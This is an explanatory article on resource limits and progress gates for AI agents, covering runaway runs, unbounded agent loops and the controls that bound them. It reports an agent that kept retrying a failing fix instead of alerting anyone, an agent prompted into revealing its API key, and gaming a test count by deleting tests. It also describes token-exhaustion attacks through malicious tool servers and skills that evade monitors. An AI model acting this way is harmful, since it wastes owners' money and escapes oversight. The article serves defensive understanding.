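# Resource limits and progress gates as controls on autonomous AI agents

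## What an agent run is, and the two controls on it

An autonomous AI agent is a language model that chooses actions in a loop and sees the result of each action before it chooses the next. People use agents to repair software, run experiments, search the web and operate other programs, often for hours with nobody watching. Each pass through the loop uses computing time, money or calls to outside services, and a run can keep using them long after it has stopped making progress.

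Two controls address this. A *resource limit* caps what a run may consume. A *progress gate*, also called a proof-of-progress checkpoint, is a point in a run that the agent may pass only if a check finds evidence that it has made progress on the task.

### The loop, one step at a time

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test, a short program that checks whether a date function returns the right weekday for 29 February. The request goes first to the *harness*, the software that sends requests to the model, carries out its actions and can stop it. The harness sends the model a prompt that combines the programmer's request with standing instructions, a list of tools the model may call (such as a command line and a file editor), and a few facts about the machine.

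The model outputs a tool request to run the test. The harness runs the test, gets an error message, adds the request and the error to the prompt, and calls the model again. On the second call, the model requests the file that contains the date function. On the third it requests an edit, and on the fourth it requests the test again, which now passes. On the fifth call the model requests no tool and writes a message to the programmer, which ends the loop. A *step* is one model call plus the action it leads to, so this job took four steps and a closing message. A *run* is everything done for one task, including any retries.

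Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. (Bolin calls the harness itself the agent, so the word's meaning varies between documents.) The most important detail for control is that Codex keeps calling the model until the model stops requesting tools and writes a message for the user. The loop would therefore have ended even if the model had announced a fix without rerunning the test after its edit. It would also have continued for as long as the model kept editing and retesting, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back. Without other controls, the model's output determines when the loop ends, and limits and gates move part of that decision outside the model.

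### Why long runs cost more than their length suggests

Models read and write text in *tokens*, each about a short word or part of one, and providers count and bill use in tokens. At every call, Codex resends the whole history of instructions, requests and results. Bolin concedes that the total data sent therefore grows with the square of the conversation's length.

If the opening prompt holds *p* tokens and each step adds *d* more, *n* calls send *np* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens in total. With an opening prompt of 10,000 tokens and 2,000 added per step, ten calls send 190,000 tokens and a hundred calls send 10.9 million, about 57 times as many.

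Harness builders can reduce this in two ways. The first is prompt caching, in which the provider reuses its earlier computation for the part of a prompt that exactly repeats the start of the previous one. When the cache works, Bolin writes, the computation needed to run the model grows linearly. But the match breaks easily, for example when the list of tools changes mid-run. The second is compaction. Once the history passes a set size, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues.

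Compaction also keeps each call in a long run within the *context window*, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call. A harness that compacts can keep the run going well past that number, so the context window doesn't limit the run as a whole. Similarly, the optional timeout on Codex's command-line tool limits how long one command can take, but not how many commands the agent can run.

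Some harnesses also let an agent start *helper agents*, each with its own loop and its own growing history. The agent fixing the date function might send one helper to find every other place that calls it and another to read the documentation. This multiplication of work from one request is called *fan-out*. Helpers are counted as part of the run because a cap on the main agent's steps would count launching a helper as a single step, even if the helper then took a hundred. Helpers may also outlive the agent that started them, each pursuing its own goals with its own accumulated context, as Foster (2026) points out in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*.

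### How long the tasks have become

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates them by *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, at which it expects an agent to succeed half the time. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's account of METR's latest update. According to that account, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks of about one human work week by November, and task length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

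These figures measure how difficult a task is, not how long an agent runs, though people often confuse the two. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a week-long task need not mean a week-long run. Such a task does usually involve many more steps than the date fix, and more places for the work to go wrong unnoticed.

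Agents also often fail at longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates, from the company's own research work, that between March and October the share of tasks agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Unsuccessful attempts use tokens too. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's token use came to 2,400 dollars a day in October, and use at the 90th percentile was 23,000 dollars.

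### How much, and whether it is worth more

A resource limit can apply to steps, tokens, time, money, tool calls or helper agents. A *hard limit* stops the run when it reaches the cap. A *soft limit* warns, slows the run down or asks a person what to do. In METR's test runs, each agent works on its task up to a hard limit on tokens and time.

A progress gate takes more setup than a resource limit. Somebody has to choose a *progress signal*, an observation that shows whether the task is advancing, and decide how often to check it. Suppose the programmer's job now has twenty failing tests instead of one. The programmer might set a limit of 40 steps and a gate at every tenth step, where the harness runs all twenty tests itself and continues only if fewer fail than at the previous gate. The programmer would also set a *completion condition*, a criterion fixed in advance for deciding whether the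 work is done. Here, the criterion is that all twenty tests pass.

Now consider two runs under these rules. In one, the agent reaches step ten with all twenty tests still failing. It has used a quarter of its allowance, so the limit has no bearing yet, but the gate stops it. In the other, the agent has fixed nineteen tests by step 40 and passed every gate on the way, and the limit stops it one test short. The first run was cheap and stuck, the second productive and too expensive for the allowance its owner had set. With only a limit, the stuck run would have spent its remaining thirty steps. With only a gate, an agent that fixed one test in every ten steps could have continued for two hundred. (Whether the gate's check deserves trust is a further problem, since deleting a failing test also lowers the count.)

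METR's data suggest that stuck runs are common enough to matter. METR makes six independent attempts at each task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, agents built on GPT-5, a model from 2025, succeeded in all six attempts on about a third of the tasks and failed in all six on another third. For the tasks that the agents always failed, another attempt under the same conditions would probably have failed too, and a token count alone would not have distinguished the failed attempts from the successful ones.

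Foster traces the gap to the way operating systems treat programs. An operating system gives a process, or running program, a fixed amount of memory and processor time regardless of its purpose. Ending a process is "simply an event, never a decision to be weighed". Foster argues that this suits agents badly, because a valuable goal may justify more spending and a poor one less. He would have the agent itself reason about its budget and the value of continuing, whereas a progress gate leaves that judgement to a check outside the agent. The agent has the most detailed record of the work, which favours Foster's approach. But in the bare loop its output already determines when the work is finished, and an owner who doubts that judgement has little reason to accept the same agent's view on whether it deserves more money.

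### Permissions, approvals and saved states

Three other mechanisms turn up in the same harnesses, and it is easy to take one of them for a limit or a gate.

| Mechanism | What it settles | In the test-fixing run |
|---|---|---|
| Resource limit | How much the run may consume | Stop after 40 steps |
| Progress gate | Whether the work has earned its continuation | Continue only if fewer tests fail than ten steps ago |
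| Permission | Which actions the agent may take at all | Edit files in the project folder and nowhere else |
| Approval | Whether a person accepts one particular action | Ask before installing new software |
| Saved state | Where an interrupted run can resume | Store the history and files every ten minutes |

Codex covers permissions and approval in a single message, which its harness inserts before the user's request. For permissions, the message describes the *sandbox*, the walled-off area in which commands run, including which folders the agent can write to and what network access it has. For approval, it contains instructions on when to ask the user before running a command. The sandbox covers only Codex's own command-line tool, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own restrictions.

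A permission doesn't limit how many times an agent can use it, so an agent allowed to run the test suite may run it ten thousand times without breaking a rule. Approvals slow a run down, which incidentally limits consumption, but a person who approves a command judges only that command. Foster describes failures that come from a sequence of locally reasonable decisions, and someone who approved each decision in turn could easily miss where they were leading.

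Saved states cause the most confusion, because engineers call them checkpoints. *Agent Checkpointing*, from the UK AI Security Institute, documents the feature in Inspect, the institute's evaluation software. At set intervals, Inspect stores the agent's messages, chosen files from the sandbox and the run's event history, so that a run of many hours can survive a crash. The interval can be set in turns, time or tokens, and the default is 500,000 tokens. The procedure doesn't check the quality of the work. METR's *Checkpointing & resume*, a guide to its own evaluation system, recommends the token interval for "even spacing by cost/progress". Token use tracks cost but is a poor measure of progress, because a stuck agent also uses tokens.

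When a run resumes from a saved state, the harness must restore the run's earlier usage, or each crash would give it a fresh allowance. Inspect now restores the run's totals for tokens, cost, turns and time, but states saved by its older versions resume with usage at zero. Inspect still does not restore usage counted against limits that cover only part of a run. METR's system lets the operator change the token, time and cost limits before resuming.

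### Older relatives

Both controls have precedents in ordinary computing. A *watchdog timer* is a counter that restarts a machine unless the machine's software resets the counter before it runs out. Engineers put watchdogs in spacecraft and industrial controllers, where nobody may be available to restart the machine by hand. Like a progress gate, a watchdog lets a program continue only if it regularly receives a signal. The signal is weak because it shows only that the program keeps reaching the instruction that resets the counter. If a program gets stuck in an endless loop that contains that instruction, the watchdog will never restart the machine.

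Resource limits come from the quotas on shared computers, where one user's program could use up the resources everyone else's needed. Unix disk quotas had soft and hard limits, as agent harnesses do now. A user could exceed the soft limit for a grace period, but the hard limit blocked further writing immediately.

The first widely used agent programs, in 2023, adopted the simplest version of this. Auto-GPT, an open-source agent, asked its user to approve each action by default. Its continuous mode skipped the approvals and let the user cap the number of cycles. LangChain, a popular library for building agents, stopped its standard loop after fifteen iterations unless the developer chose another number. That is three times as many as the date fix needed, but on a task that takes a person a week, an agent could use all fifteen just reading the files.

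## Runaway runs and what causes them

A *runaway run* is a run that keeps consuming resources or acting without advancing its task, or that goes beyond what its owner would accept. Examples include an agent that repeats one failing command all night and an agent that produces an excellent market summary for 3,000 dollars when its owner expected to pay five. Somebody can recognise the stuck agent by looking at its work, but recognising the expensive one requires knowing what the owner would have accepted. Many owners don't work that out until they see the bill.

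Length and cost alone don't identify a runaway. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) opens with the story of an engineering team that deployed four specialised research agents in late 2025. Two of the agents were stuck in a loop of clarification requests for eleven days, until an invoice for 47,000 dollars arrived. The team had set no stop conditions and no budget, and nobody was watching the cost. The bill averages about 4,300 dollars a day, which is above the median daily use by OpenAI's researchers in October and far below the 90th percentile. In a company that spends at that rate, a daily total would not have singled out the two agents, which were runaways because their messages did not advance the research.

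The evidence for this story is thin. Ye and Tan cite a single source and name neither the team nor the provider that sent the invoice. The failure is plausible, and the flaw that would allow it appears in published code, but the figures of eleven days and 47,000 dollars are best treated as anecdotal.

A long run can also be what its owner wants. An agent that works for nine hours and repairs another test every few minutes is not a runaway, unless the repairs were worth less to the owner than the cost of running the model.

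### Loops with no effective bound

Some runs have no guaranteed end because of how the harness is written. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, call this failure an *infinite agentic loop*. They define it as a path through the program that repeatedly triggers model calls, tool calls, other agents or workflow steps, with no effective termination condition covering that path. The repeated actions must also consume resources or enlarge the stored history. "Infinite" is a little misleading, because a loop that nearly always ends still qualifies if nothing guarantees that it will.

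Every agent runs in a loop. The design is faulty when the loop's exit depends entirely on something the programmer doesn't control, such as the model's output, a tool's result, an error or another agent's reply.

Their worked example comes from bisheng, an open-source project that includes a wrapper (a layer of code around a model call) for models from the Chinese company Moonshot. The wrapper works like this:

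1. The code sends the message history to the model.
2. It reads a status field in the response, which shows whether the model finished its answer or stopped to request a tool.
3. If the model requested a web search, the code adds the request and a matching tool message to the history.
4. If the status field shows a tool request, the code returns to step 1 with the longer history.

Normally the model presumably requests a search or two and then answers, which ends the loop. But the code doesn't count searches or track elapsed time, so the loop would continue as long as the model kept requesting searches, and each call would cost more than the last.

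The code can also get stuck in a second way. If the model's first request is for a tool other than web search, a `break` statement ends the inner loop that goes through the requests, but not the outer loop that calls the model. The code has added nothing to the history, and the status field still shows a tool request, so the outer loop calls the model again with the same messages. This repeats for as long as the model gives the same response.

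Hou and colleagues wrote a program, IAL-Scan, that looks for such loops by analyzing source code without running it. It translates projects written with eight agent frameworks (libraries for building agents) into one common description. From that description it builds a graph of which pieces of code can lead to which others, then searches the graph for cycles. It keeps a cycle that reaches a costly call or a growing history, unless an effective bound covers it. A language model, GPT-5.5, then filters these candidates, and two of the researchers manually review those that remain.

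They ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 Python agent projects from GitHub, leaving out tutorials and isolated examples. The graph search produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the model filter cut them to 74. The reviewers confirmed 68 of the 74 as failures, in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. The six false alarms were real agent loops, but each had a bound that IAL-Scan missed, such as a counter outside the loop body. The 68 confirmed failures divide as follows.

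| What sends the run round again | Failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| A retry after an error or a rejected answer | 17 | 10 |
| Another tool request from the model | 16 | 11 |
| Another message in a conversation between agents | 14 | 13 |
| A workflow step that leads back to an earlier one | 9 | 8 |
| A message that re-enters the system | 7 | 2 |
| A nested agent run, a delegated task or an evaluator's feedback | 5 | 4 |

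Two frameworks, LangGraph and AutoGen, account for 45 of the 68. In both, the developer declares which component can hand over to which, and the framework runs the loop, so a programmer reading the project's own code may not see one.

The 68 confirmed cases are loops that could run away. The reviewers confirmed each one by reading the code and agreeing that no strong bound covered the loop, not by observing a runaway run.

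The precision figure also leaves out the loops that IAL-Scan missed. Hou and colleagues looked for these by running two other tools, the coding agent Codex and GPT-5.5 with a plain prompt, on the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had found candidates. The tools flagged 239 places that IAL-Scan had not reported, and seven of them were real failures. That puts IAL-Scan's share of the known failures at 68 out of 75, or 91%. The true share is probably lower, because the two tools did not search the other 6,285 projects, where IAL-Scan had found no candidates. The model filter is also inconsistent, and in two repeat runs on the same candidates it kept only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed failures. The 47 projects, about 0.7% of the collection, are therefore a minimum.

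### Why a limit can exist and still miss the loop

These developers probably had limits available, since Ye and Tan compared eight agent frameworks and found that all of them offer a cap on iterations and a timeout. According to Hou and colleagues, such a cap fails to help when the developer leaves it out, switches it off, sets it to a value that has no effect, or attaches it to the wrong part of the program.

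A misplaced cap is the hardest of these mistakes to notice. Suppose a harness gives an agent fifteen turns to write a report, passes the report to a second model for grading, and restarts the agent with another fifteen turns if the grade is too low. After 200 rejections, the agent may have taken 3,000 turns without any attempt exceeding its limit. To stop this run, the developer needs to cap either the number of attempts or the total number of turns across all attempts.

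A cap can also sit too far out. The loop in bisheng is inside a model wrapper, so the rest of the program sees one model call, however many calls the wrapper actually makes. A harness that counted steps from outside would count one step and wait. (The helper agents of the previous section escape a step count in the same way.)

Some stopping rules do not reliably limit a run because they depend on the model's output. AutoGen, for example, lets developers end a conversation between agents when one of them sends a message that meets a termination test, which works only if an agent eventually sends such a message. Hou and colleagues found that the exit depended on the model's output in a similar way in 26 of the 68 failures. IAL-Scan records such an exit but does not count it as a bound. This seems right, because the runs that most need stopping are those where the model's assessment of its own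 situation is wrong.

### Retrying an action that keeps failing

Retry loops are the largest group in the table. In LiteRAG, another of the open-source projects, the planner requests a plan from a model and repeats the request until the program can parse the reply and accept the plan. The code discards parsing errors without reporting them, and the program returns to "not yet successful" when it rejects a plan. The loop has no cap on attempts and no timeout, so it will continue for as long as the model produces malformed plans.

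The same pattern appears in a virtual assistant that NVIDIA publishes as a blueprint for developers. If the model returns an empty answer, the code adds the instruction "Respond with a real output" to the history and calls the model again. The code doesn't count these attempts, and each one lengthens the history.

Retrying is sensible when the cause of the failure is temporary. A busy server may respond ten seconds later, and a model that produced a malformed plan may well produce a good one on the next attempt. But a corrupted record will cause the same error on every attempt. A simple retry loop handles both kinds of failure the same way. An agent can sometimes distinguish them from the error message, but it can also try a slightly different repair each time, so no two attempts look quite alike.

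In the best-known recent case, an accounting agent made more than 15,000 expensive API calls (requests to an outside service) in under an hour, according to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026). The agent ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions, with no attacker involved. The case comes from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report on what staff at Google's security firm had observed over the previous year.

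Churchill (2026) retells the case in more detail in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. A global financial-services company had assigned the agent to reconcile anomalies in its ledger and given it direct read and write access to its billing databases. The agent found a corrupted empty value, and the formatting tool it called to handle the record failed. The agent kept attempting corrections instead of stopping or alerting a person, and each attempt triggered more paid calls.

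The figures work out to more than four calls a second, at a little over three dollars each. An agent that waits for every result before it acts again would struggle to reach that rate, so some of the calls probably ran in parallel or came in batches from single steps, though Churchill doesn't say whether they did. If so, fan-out also contributed to the failure.

This case has better support than the 47,000-dollar loop because its source is a named security firm, Mandiant. But the press account and the blog post both rely on Mandiant, since Churchill, who writes for a company that runs its own agents, had no separate access to the incident. Mandiant also sells security services, which gives it some interest in cautionary tales. The sequence of events is believable, but the affected company remains anonymous and outsiders cannot check the totals.

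### Varied work that never converges

A retry loop is fairly easy to notice because its steps usually resemble one another. But an agent can also fail to make progress while doing something different at every step. In the programmer's job from the previous section, with its twenty failing tests, suppose the agent changes the date function to fix the seventh test, and this breaks the twelfth. Fixing the twelfth breaks the third, and fixing the third breaks the seventh again. Each edit is a reasonable response to the latest error, and no two commands in a row are the same, but the number of failing tests might stay at around twenty until the budget runs out.

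Hou and colleagues exclude from IAL-Scan any behaviour that makes no progress if the source code alone doesn't reveal it. It's hard to see how they could do otherwise, because a productive run and a wandering run can use the same harness, with the same loop and limits, and differ only in the task, the model and what happens along the way. Even for ordinary programs, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide in every case whether a program will halt. IAL-Scan avoids that problem by checking for a bound instead of predicting what the loop will do. A project can therefore pass the scan and still waste its whole allowance on every run.

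The two clarifying agents probably belong here. Ye and Tan don't describe the messages, but two language models that keep asking each other for clarification would rarely send the same words twice, so a check for exact repetition would have missed them. This kind of run is possible when the code sets no cap on turns in a conversation between agents. That flaw accounts for 14 of the 68 confirmed failures and appears in 13 projects, more than any other pattern in the table.

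It is hard to say how often live agents wander like this. GPT-5 agents failed some of METR's tasks at every attempt, as the previous section described. Some of those attempts must have involved long stretches of unproductive work, but the failure count doesn't show how many. *Agents of Chaos* describes a live laboratory in which agents had email accounts, file systems and command lines. Twenty AI researchers interacted with them for two weeks, some as ordinary users and some as adversaries. Shapira and colleagues observed uncontrolled resource consumption, among other behaviours. The study was exploratory and presents eleven case studies selected as representative, so it shows that the problem occurs outside simulations but not how often.

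### Fan-out

Retries add work one attempt at a time, but fan-out, in which each task starts several more, multiplies it. Suppose a research agent looks up a topic and finds *b* related topics, then looks up each of those and finds *b* more for each, and continues for *d* levels. The number of lookups is 1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d*. With five related topics each time, two levels take 31 lookups, four take 781 and six take 19,531. If a separate helper handles each topic, every helper may finish in a few steps, well within its own limit, so the excess appears only in the total for the run.

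Forcepoint, a security company, simulated an attack that causes a runaway run. SC Media reports that the company gave a research assistant agent a poisoned source, which answered every lookup with an inflated list of related topics. The agent followed its instructions to investigate related items and made 500 tool calls, at a simulated cost of 10 dollars. A second version had a call budget, a depth limit and a *circuit breaker*, which stops the run when tasks multiply too fast, and it made only one call, for two cents.

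Both results depend heavily on settings that Forcepoint chose. The company capped the unprotected agent at 500 calls and priced each call at two cents, so the cap, not the attack, determined the 10-dollar total. The source was a simulated lookup, not a live website. SC Media didn't report whether the protected agent produced any useful research, and it may well have stopped too early, since it made only one lookup. Forcepoint told SC Media that it had not yet seen this kind of attack in the real world. The simulation does illustrate the mechanism. Jyotika Singh, the researcher behind it, expects costs to grow faster than linearly without a cap, because one call can return several new items to pursue.

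The scenario comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), whose lists of security risks many software companies use as a reference. OWASP's category for it, *unbounded consumption*, covers applications that lack proper controls on how users and agents consume resources. The category is wider than runaway runs, since it also includes attackers who send huge numbers of queries to copy a model. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* puts it sixth in the 2026 list, up from tenth in 2025. The list ranks risks by a community's judgement of how serious they are, not by a count of incidents, so the rise reflects growing concern.

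Even without fan-out, an agent's cost per turn can rise as it rereads its growing history, and this can make fan-out more expensive. In OWASP's example, a turn might cost about a tenth of a cent at the start of a session and 50 cents by the hundredth turn. If the cost rises steadily, the session costs about $25 in total. No single request looks unusual, and OWASP notes that many such sessions running at once can cost hundreds of dollars without triggering a limit on request rates.

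### Consumption that an attacker induces

If a harness already contains an unbounded loop, an attacker may only need to supply input that reliably causes a parsing error. Hou and colleagues assume an adversary who cannot touch the code and can only supply ordinary input, such as a document, a support ticket or a web address. They judge that 65 of the 68 failures could exhaust the owner's budget for model calls, and that 65 could tie up the model service so that other users can't reach it.

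An attacker can also make an agent use more tokens even when its harness works normally. Earlier attacks tried to make a model write an extremely long answer, but providers and developers cap the length of a single response. The attack in *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gets around this cap by spreading the excess over several responses. If one response can hold *M* tokens, an agent that calls a tool *n* times can produce up to *nM* tokens.

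The attacker controls one tool server, a program that offers a tool to agents over a standard connection. The attacker changes only the text around the tool's real result, leaving the result itself, the model, the harness and the user's request unaltered. The agent must work through numbered stages, writing a long piece of filler at each one, before the server releases the result. An automated search adjusts the wording to raise the cost while still letting the agent complete the task.

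Zhou and colleagues tested the attack on six models with 464 requests from two collections of tool-use problems. The largest increase was for Mistral Large, whose average output per request rose from 87 tokens to 57,255, a factor of 658. On that set of problems, Mistral Large completed 83.8% of the tasks without the attack. With it, 78.2% of requests both triggered the long procedure and ended in a correct answer. Among the six models, the widest gap between those two figures was 19 percentage points, for a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek's output. Some of the gap may come from requests that the agent completed without triggering the long procedure.

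The headline ratio depends as much on a model's ordinary token use as on the attack. Under attack, every model averaged between about 57,000 and 90,000 output tokens per request. The model with the smallest ratio, 65.5, already used 1,298 tokens on an ordinary request, and it used more tokens under attack than Mistral Large did. With a cap of 16,384 tokens per response and six tool calls, the maximum was 98,304 tokens, and some averages came close to it.

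The attack also slowed an unrelated, harmless workload on the same machines by about half on average. Safety monitors that read the whole exchange flagged the attack less than 3% of the time, because the agent did nothing that looked dangerous and its final answer was usually right. These runs count as runaways because of the resources they use, even though the agent finishes the task. The numbered stages even make the agent appear to be progressing. In the tests, caps on the whole session limited the damage but did not reliably stop the attack.

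All of this happened in a simulator, with fixed tool results and one tool per task. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar attack in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that users extend with *skills*, which are packages of instructions and code that anyone can publish. Their malicious skill also requires a procedure with several stages before it returns a correct result. They tested it at three strengths in complete installations, with three commercial models and real accounts.

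| Model | Input tokens, normal request | Input tokens, strongest attack | Cost per request | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 218,697 (16.4 times) | $0.02 to $0.29 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 154,844 (2.9 times) | $0.01 to $0.02 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 310,394 (5.1 times) | $0.19 to $1.01 | No |

The increases are far smaller than in the simulator, partly because of how the models behaved. OpenClaw agents can run code, so they could generate the filler with short scripts instead of writing it out. Gemini produced no more than 1,273 output tokens at any strength. Most of the extra consumption came from rereading the history, which grew with every stage. The baselines also differ, because an ordinary OpenClaw request already carries thousands of tokens of instructions, while Mistral Large's 87 tokens in the simulator were output alone.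 The input ratio of 16 is therefore not directly comparable with the output ratio of 658.

Dong and colleagues compared the attack with typical requests, not with the same task step by step, so their ratios are approximate. They calculated costs at list prices and treat the resulting figures as upper bounds, since providers charge less for cached text, and about 90% of Gemini's input under the strongest attack was cached. Even at list prices, the most expensive request cost about a dollar. The harm would come from repetition, since a skill that ran every hour on Gemini would cost roughly 206 dollars a month instead of 14, and the user may see nothing while scheduled runs happen. They did not test this because they kept scheduled runs switched off to protect their own accounts.

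Under the strongest attack, Claude's run consumed more than any of the others and still failed to return the expected answer. An attacker who only wants to waste money still succeeds, and the owner pays for the failed run and then probably pays again for a second attempt.

Theft of an account can cost far more than any of these attacks, even without a runaway run. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* describes an incident at METR in which an attacker found an exposed control page for an agent and prompted the agent to reveal its *API key*, the password-like code that lets software use a paid model. The attacker used the key for about three weeks, spending model credits that METR valued at about $600,000. A spending cap on the key could have counted those credits, but limits on METR's own runs could not, because the attacker's calls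 were not part of those runs.

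## Resource limits and how they are enforced

A harness enforces a limit by counting something, and what it counts largely determines which runaway runs the limit can stop. A cap on steps stops an agent that keeps repeating failing commands, but it does little about one that reads an enormous file at every step. Even a well-chosen cap fails if the harness counts the wrong thing or checks the count too late.

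### What each kind of cap can stop

Steps are the easiest resource to count because the harness needs no price list or data from the model provider. A step cap ends any loop that passes through the counter, but products define steps differently. According to Anthropic, the turn cap in the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, counts only turns in which the model uses a tool. A step cap also does not limit the size of each step.

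A token cap limits how much text the model processes, so it also stops runs whose steps grow too large. Developers can easily set the wrong cap. In the software that Docker's *Budget* documents, `max_tokens` in a budget limits the total input and output of a run, while a model setting with the same name limits only the length of one response. The attack in *Beyond Max Tokens* got around this kind of per-response limit.

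A time limit can end a hung run that a token limit might miss, such as one that uses no tokens while it waits for a tool that never returns. It is a weak control on spending, because an agent can spend a lot quickly. The accounting agent in the previous section spent about $50,000 in under an hour, so a one-hour limit would not have stopped it. Harnesses measure and enforce time limits differently. Docker counts only the agents' working time, so that a session doesn't run out of time while the user reads and types. Its limit does not interrupt a call in progress, whereas Guild, a platform for running agents, terminates the command in progress when a turn passes one hour.

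Owners usually care most about money, and a money cap can cover several models with different prices, but it is accurate only if the price data is. When Docker's software has no price for a model, such as a privately hosted one, it leaves that model's use out of the total and shows a warning. The Claude Agent SDK estimates cost by multiplying token counts by prices from a table that normally ships with the software, and Anthropic warns that the estimate can differ from the actual bill.

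Tool calls need their own cap because each one can cost money twice, once for the outside service and again for the tokens to process the result (Amazon Web Services guidance, *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*). A cap can also apply to a single tool, so an agent might be allowed six web searches but unlimited file reads. A cap on tool calls has no effect on an agent that spends its budget on long answers and calls no tools.

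A harness can limit how many helper agents a run starts in total, how many work at once, or how many levels deep helpers can start their own helpers. A limit on simultaneous helpers controls the rate of spending but not the total, because a run limited to four helpers at a time can still start a thousand over its course. A depth limit alone still allows the fan-out described in the previous section.

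Byte caps limit the size of individual items. Guild refuses to save an agent's state if it exceeds 8 MiB. TokenOps, Microsoft's system for controlling the cost of a run, stores an oversized tool result elsewhere and gives the agent a reference to it. Without such a cap, a single item can be too large for a model's context. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) describes an image that, once converted to text, overflowed the context by a factor of 31. But byte caps are a poor control on cost, because a short request can also set off expensive work.

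An agent's own code can loop without ever waiting for a model or a tool. Such a loop uses almost nothing except processor time, so there are no calls or tokens to count. Guild stops it after 10,000 program steps without a pause.

Because no single cap covers everything, AWS recommends separate budgets for each cycle of the loop, each task and each day. It also recommends throttling, which slows calls as the daily budget runs low. Ordinary heavy use then continues at a lower rate, while a hard cutoff ends a runaway session. Throttling doesn't reduce what a runaway session eventually spends, but it gives people more time to notice it.

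TokenOps switches the agent to a cheaper model at about 80% of the budget and inserts an instruction to answer with what it already has. Once the budget is spent, it refuses all further calls until an operator resumes the run. Microsoft reports that in 27 trials the average cost of a run fell from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents, and 26 runs succeeded within the cap, compared with 18 without controls. Microsoft was testing its own product, and some of the saving presumably came from the cheaper models, so a cap alone might have saved less.

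### Steps, tokens and the bill

Suppose an agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions, adds 2,000 at every step and resends everything each time. By the formula in the first section, the agent reads 50 × 5,000 + 2,000 × 50 × 49 / 2 tokens over 50 steps, or about 2.7 million. Over 100 steps it reads about 10.4 million, nearly four times as many, and 7.7 million of those come in the second 50 steps.

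A step cap also doesn't limit how many tokens each step adds. An owner might cap a run at 50 steps to hold it to 2.7 million tokens, expecting each step to add 2,000. If the agent's tools return longer results and each step adds 10,000 instead, the agent will read 12.5 million tokens in those 50 steps. The owner could then pay for more than four times as many tokens as planned, even though the cap was enforced.

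*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that input tokens account for most of the cost of coding agents, and that these agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a coding chat. An owner can't simply estimate the usual cost of a step from earlier runs, because two identical runs of one prompt can differ by a factor of 30 in tokens, according to a finding cited in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026).

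A token cap comes closer to capping spending, but providers charge different prices for different types of tokens. *Context Has a Price* (2026) gives the cost of a run as *U* + *cC* + *pO*, where *U* is the number of fresh input tokens, *C* is the number of input tokens the provider could reuse from its cache, and *O* is the number of output tokens. *c* and *p* are the prices of a cached token and an output token relative to a fresh input token.

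If cached input costs a tenth as much as fresh input, the input cost of the 50-step run depends on how often the cache works. If it works at every call, only 103,000 of the 2.7 million input tokens are fresh, and the input costs as much as about 363,000 fresh tokens. If it fails at every call, all 2.7 million are charged at the fresh rate, which costs more than seven times as much for the same token count.

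Cutting tokens can increase cost. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool results raised the cost by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing and reread it.

A token budget that excludes cached tokens can miss most of a run's input cost. Guild's budget excludes them, so it would count at most 103,000 of the 50-step run's input tokens. Even at a tenth of the normal price, the cached tokens would make up about 70% of the input cost. Guild acknowledges this gap in its documentation and tells customers to limit their spending with a money budget instead.

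### Counting outside the agent, before the spending

An agent could keep its own tally, and many harnesses do put the remaining budget in the prompt so that the agent can plan around it. Like a loop exit that depends on the model's output, though, such a tally can't guarantee that the run stops. AWS recommends placing the controls outside the agent's loop, so that text which manipulates the agent can't get it past the budget. Microsoft keeps models out of enforcement altogether, and ordinary code compares a total with a cap. (This protects the limit only if the agent can't edit the code or its settings.)

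Ye and Tan point out that a harness can get a call's token count only after the call ends, and it can't reliably stop a call midway. A harness that checks the total after each call therefore detects an overrun only after the owner has incurred the charge. Docker's software checks between turns, and the sample message in its documentation shows a run that stopped after spending $0.0312 against a limit of $0.0300.

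Even an overrun of one call can be large, because calls grow as the history does. In the 100-step example above, the first call reads 5,000 tokens and the last reads 203,000. If several helpers have calls in progress when the total passes the cap, all of those calls add to the overrun.

Khan compared ways of enforcing a two-cent spending cap on a retry loop taken from a real bug report. Three systems limited only steps or turns, and two tracked spending but checked it after each call. All five overspent in all 30 runs. Khan's own library never overspent, because it reserves the worst-case cost before each call and blocks the call if that cost exceeds the remaining budget.

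Thirty out of thirty is weaker evidence than it looks, because Khan set the model's randomness to zero and the runs were close to copies of one another. Khan therefore puts more weight on a separate test of 160 runs with varied randomness, in which the library again never overspent. The step caps were also bound to do badly, since they don't limit spending. Khan included them because developers use them as spending limits. In another test, with a budget of about half a cent, they let spending on the wordiest model reach nearly fourteen times that amount.

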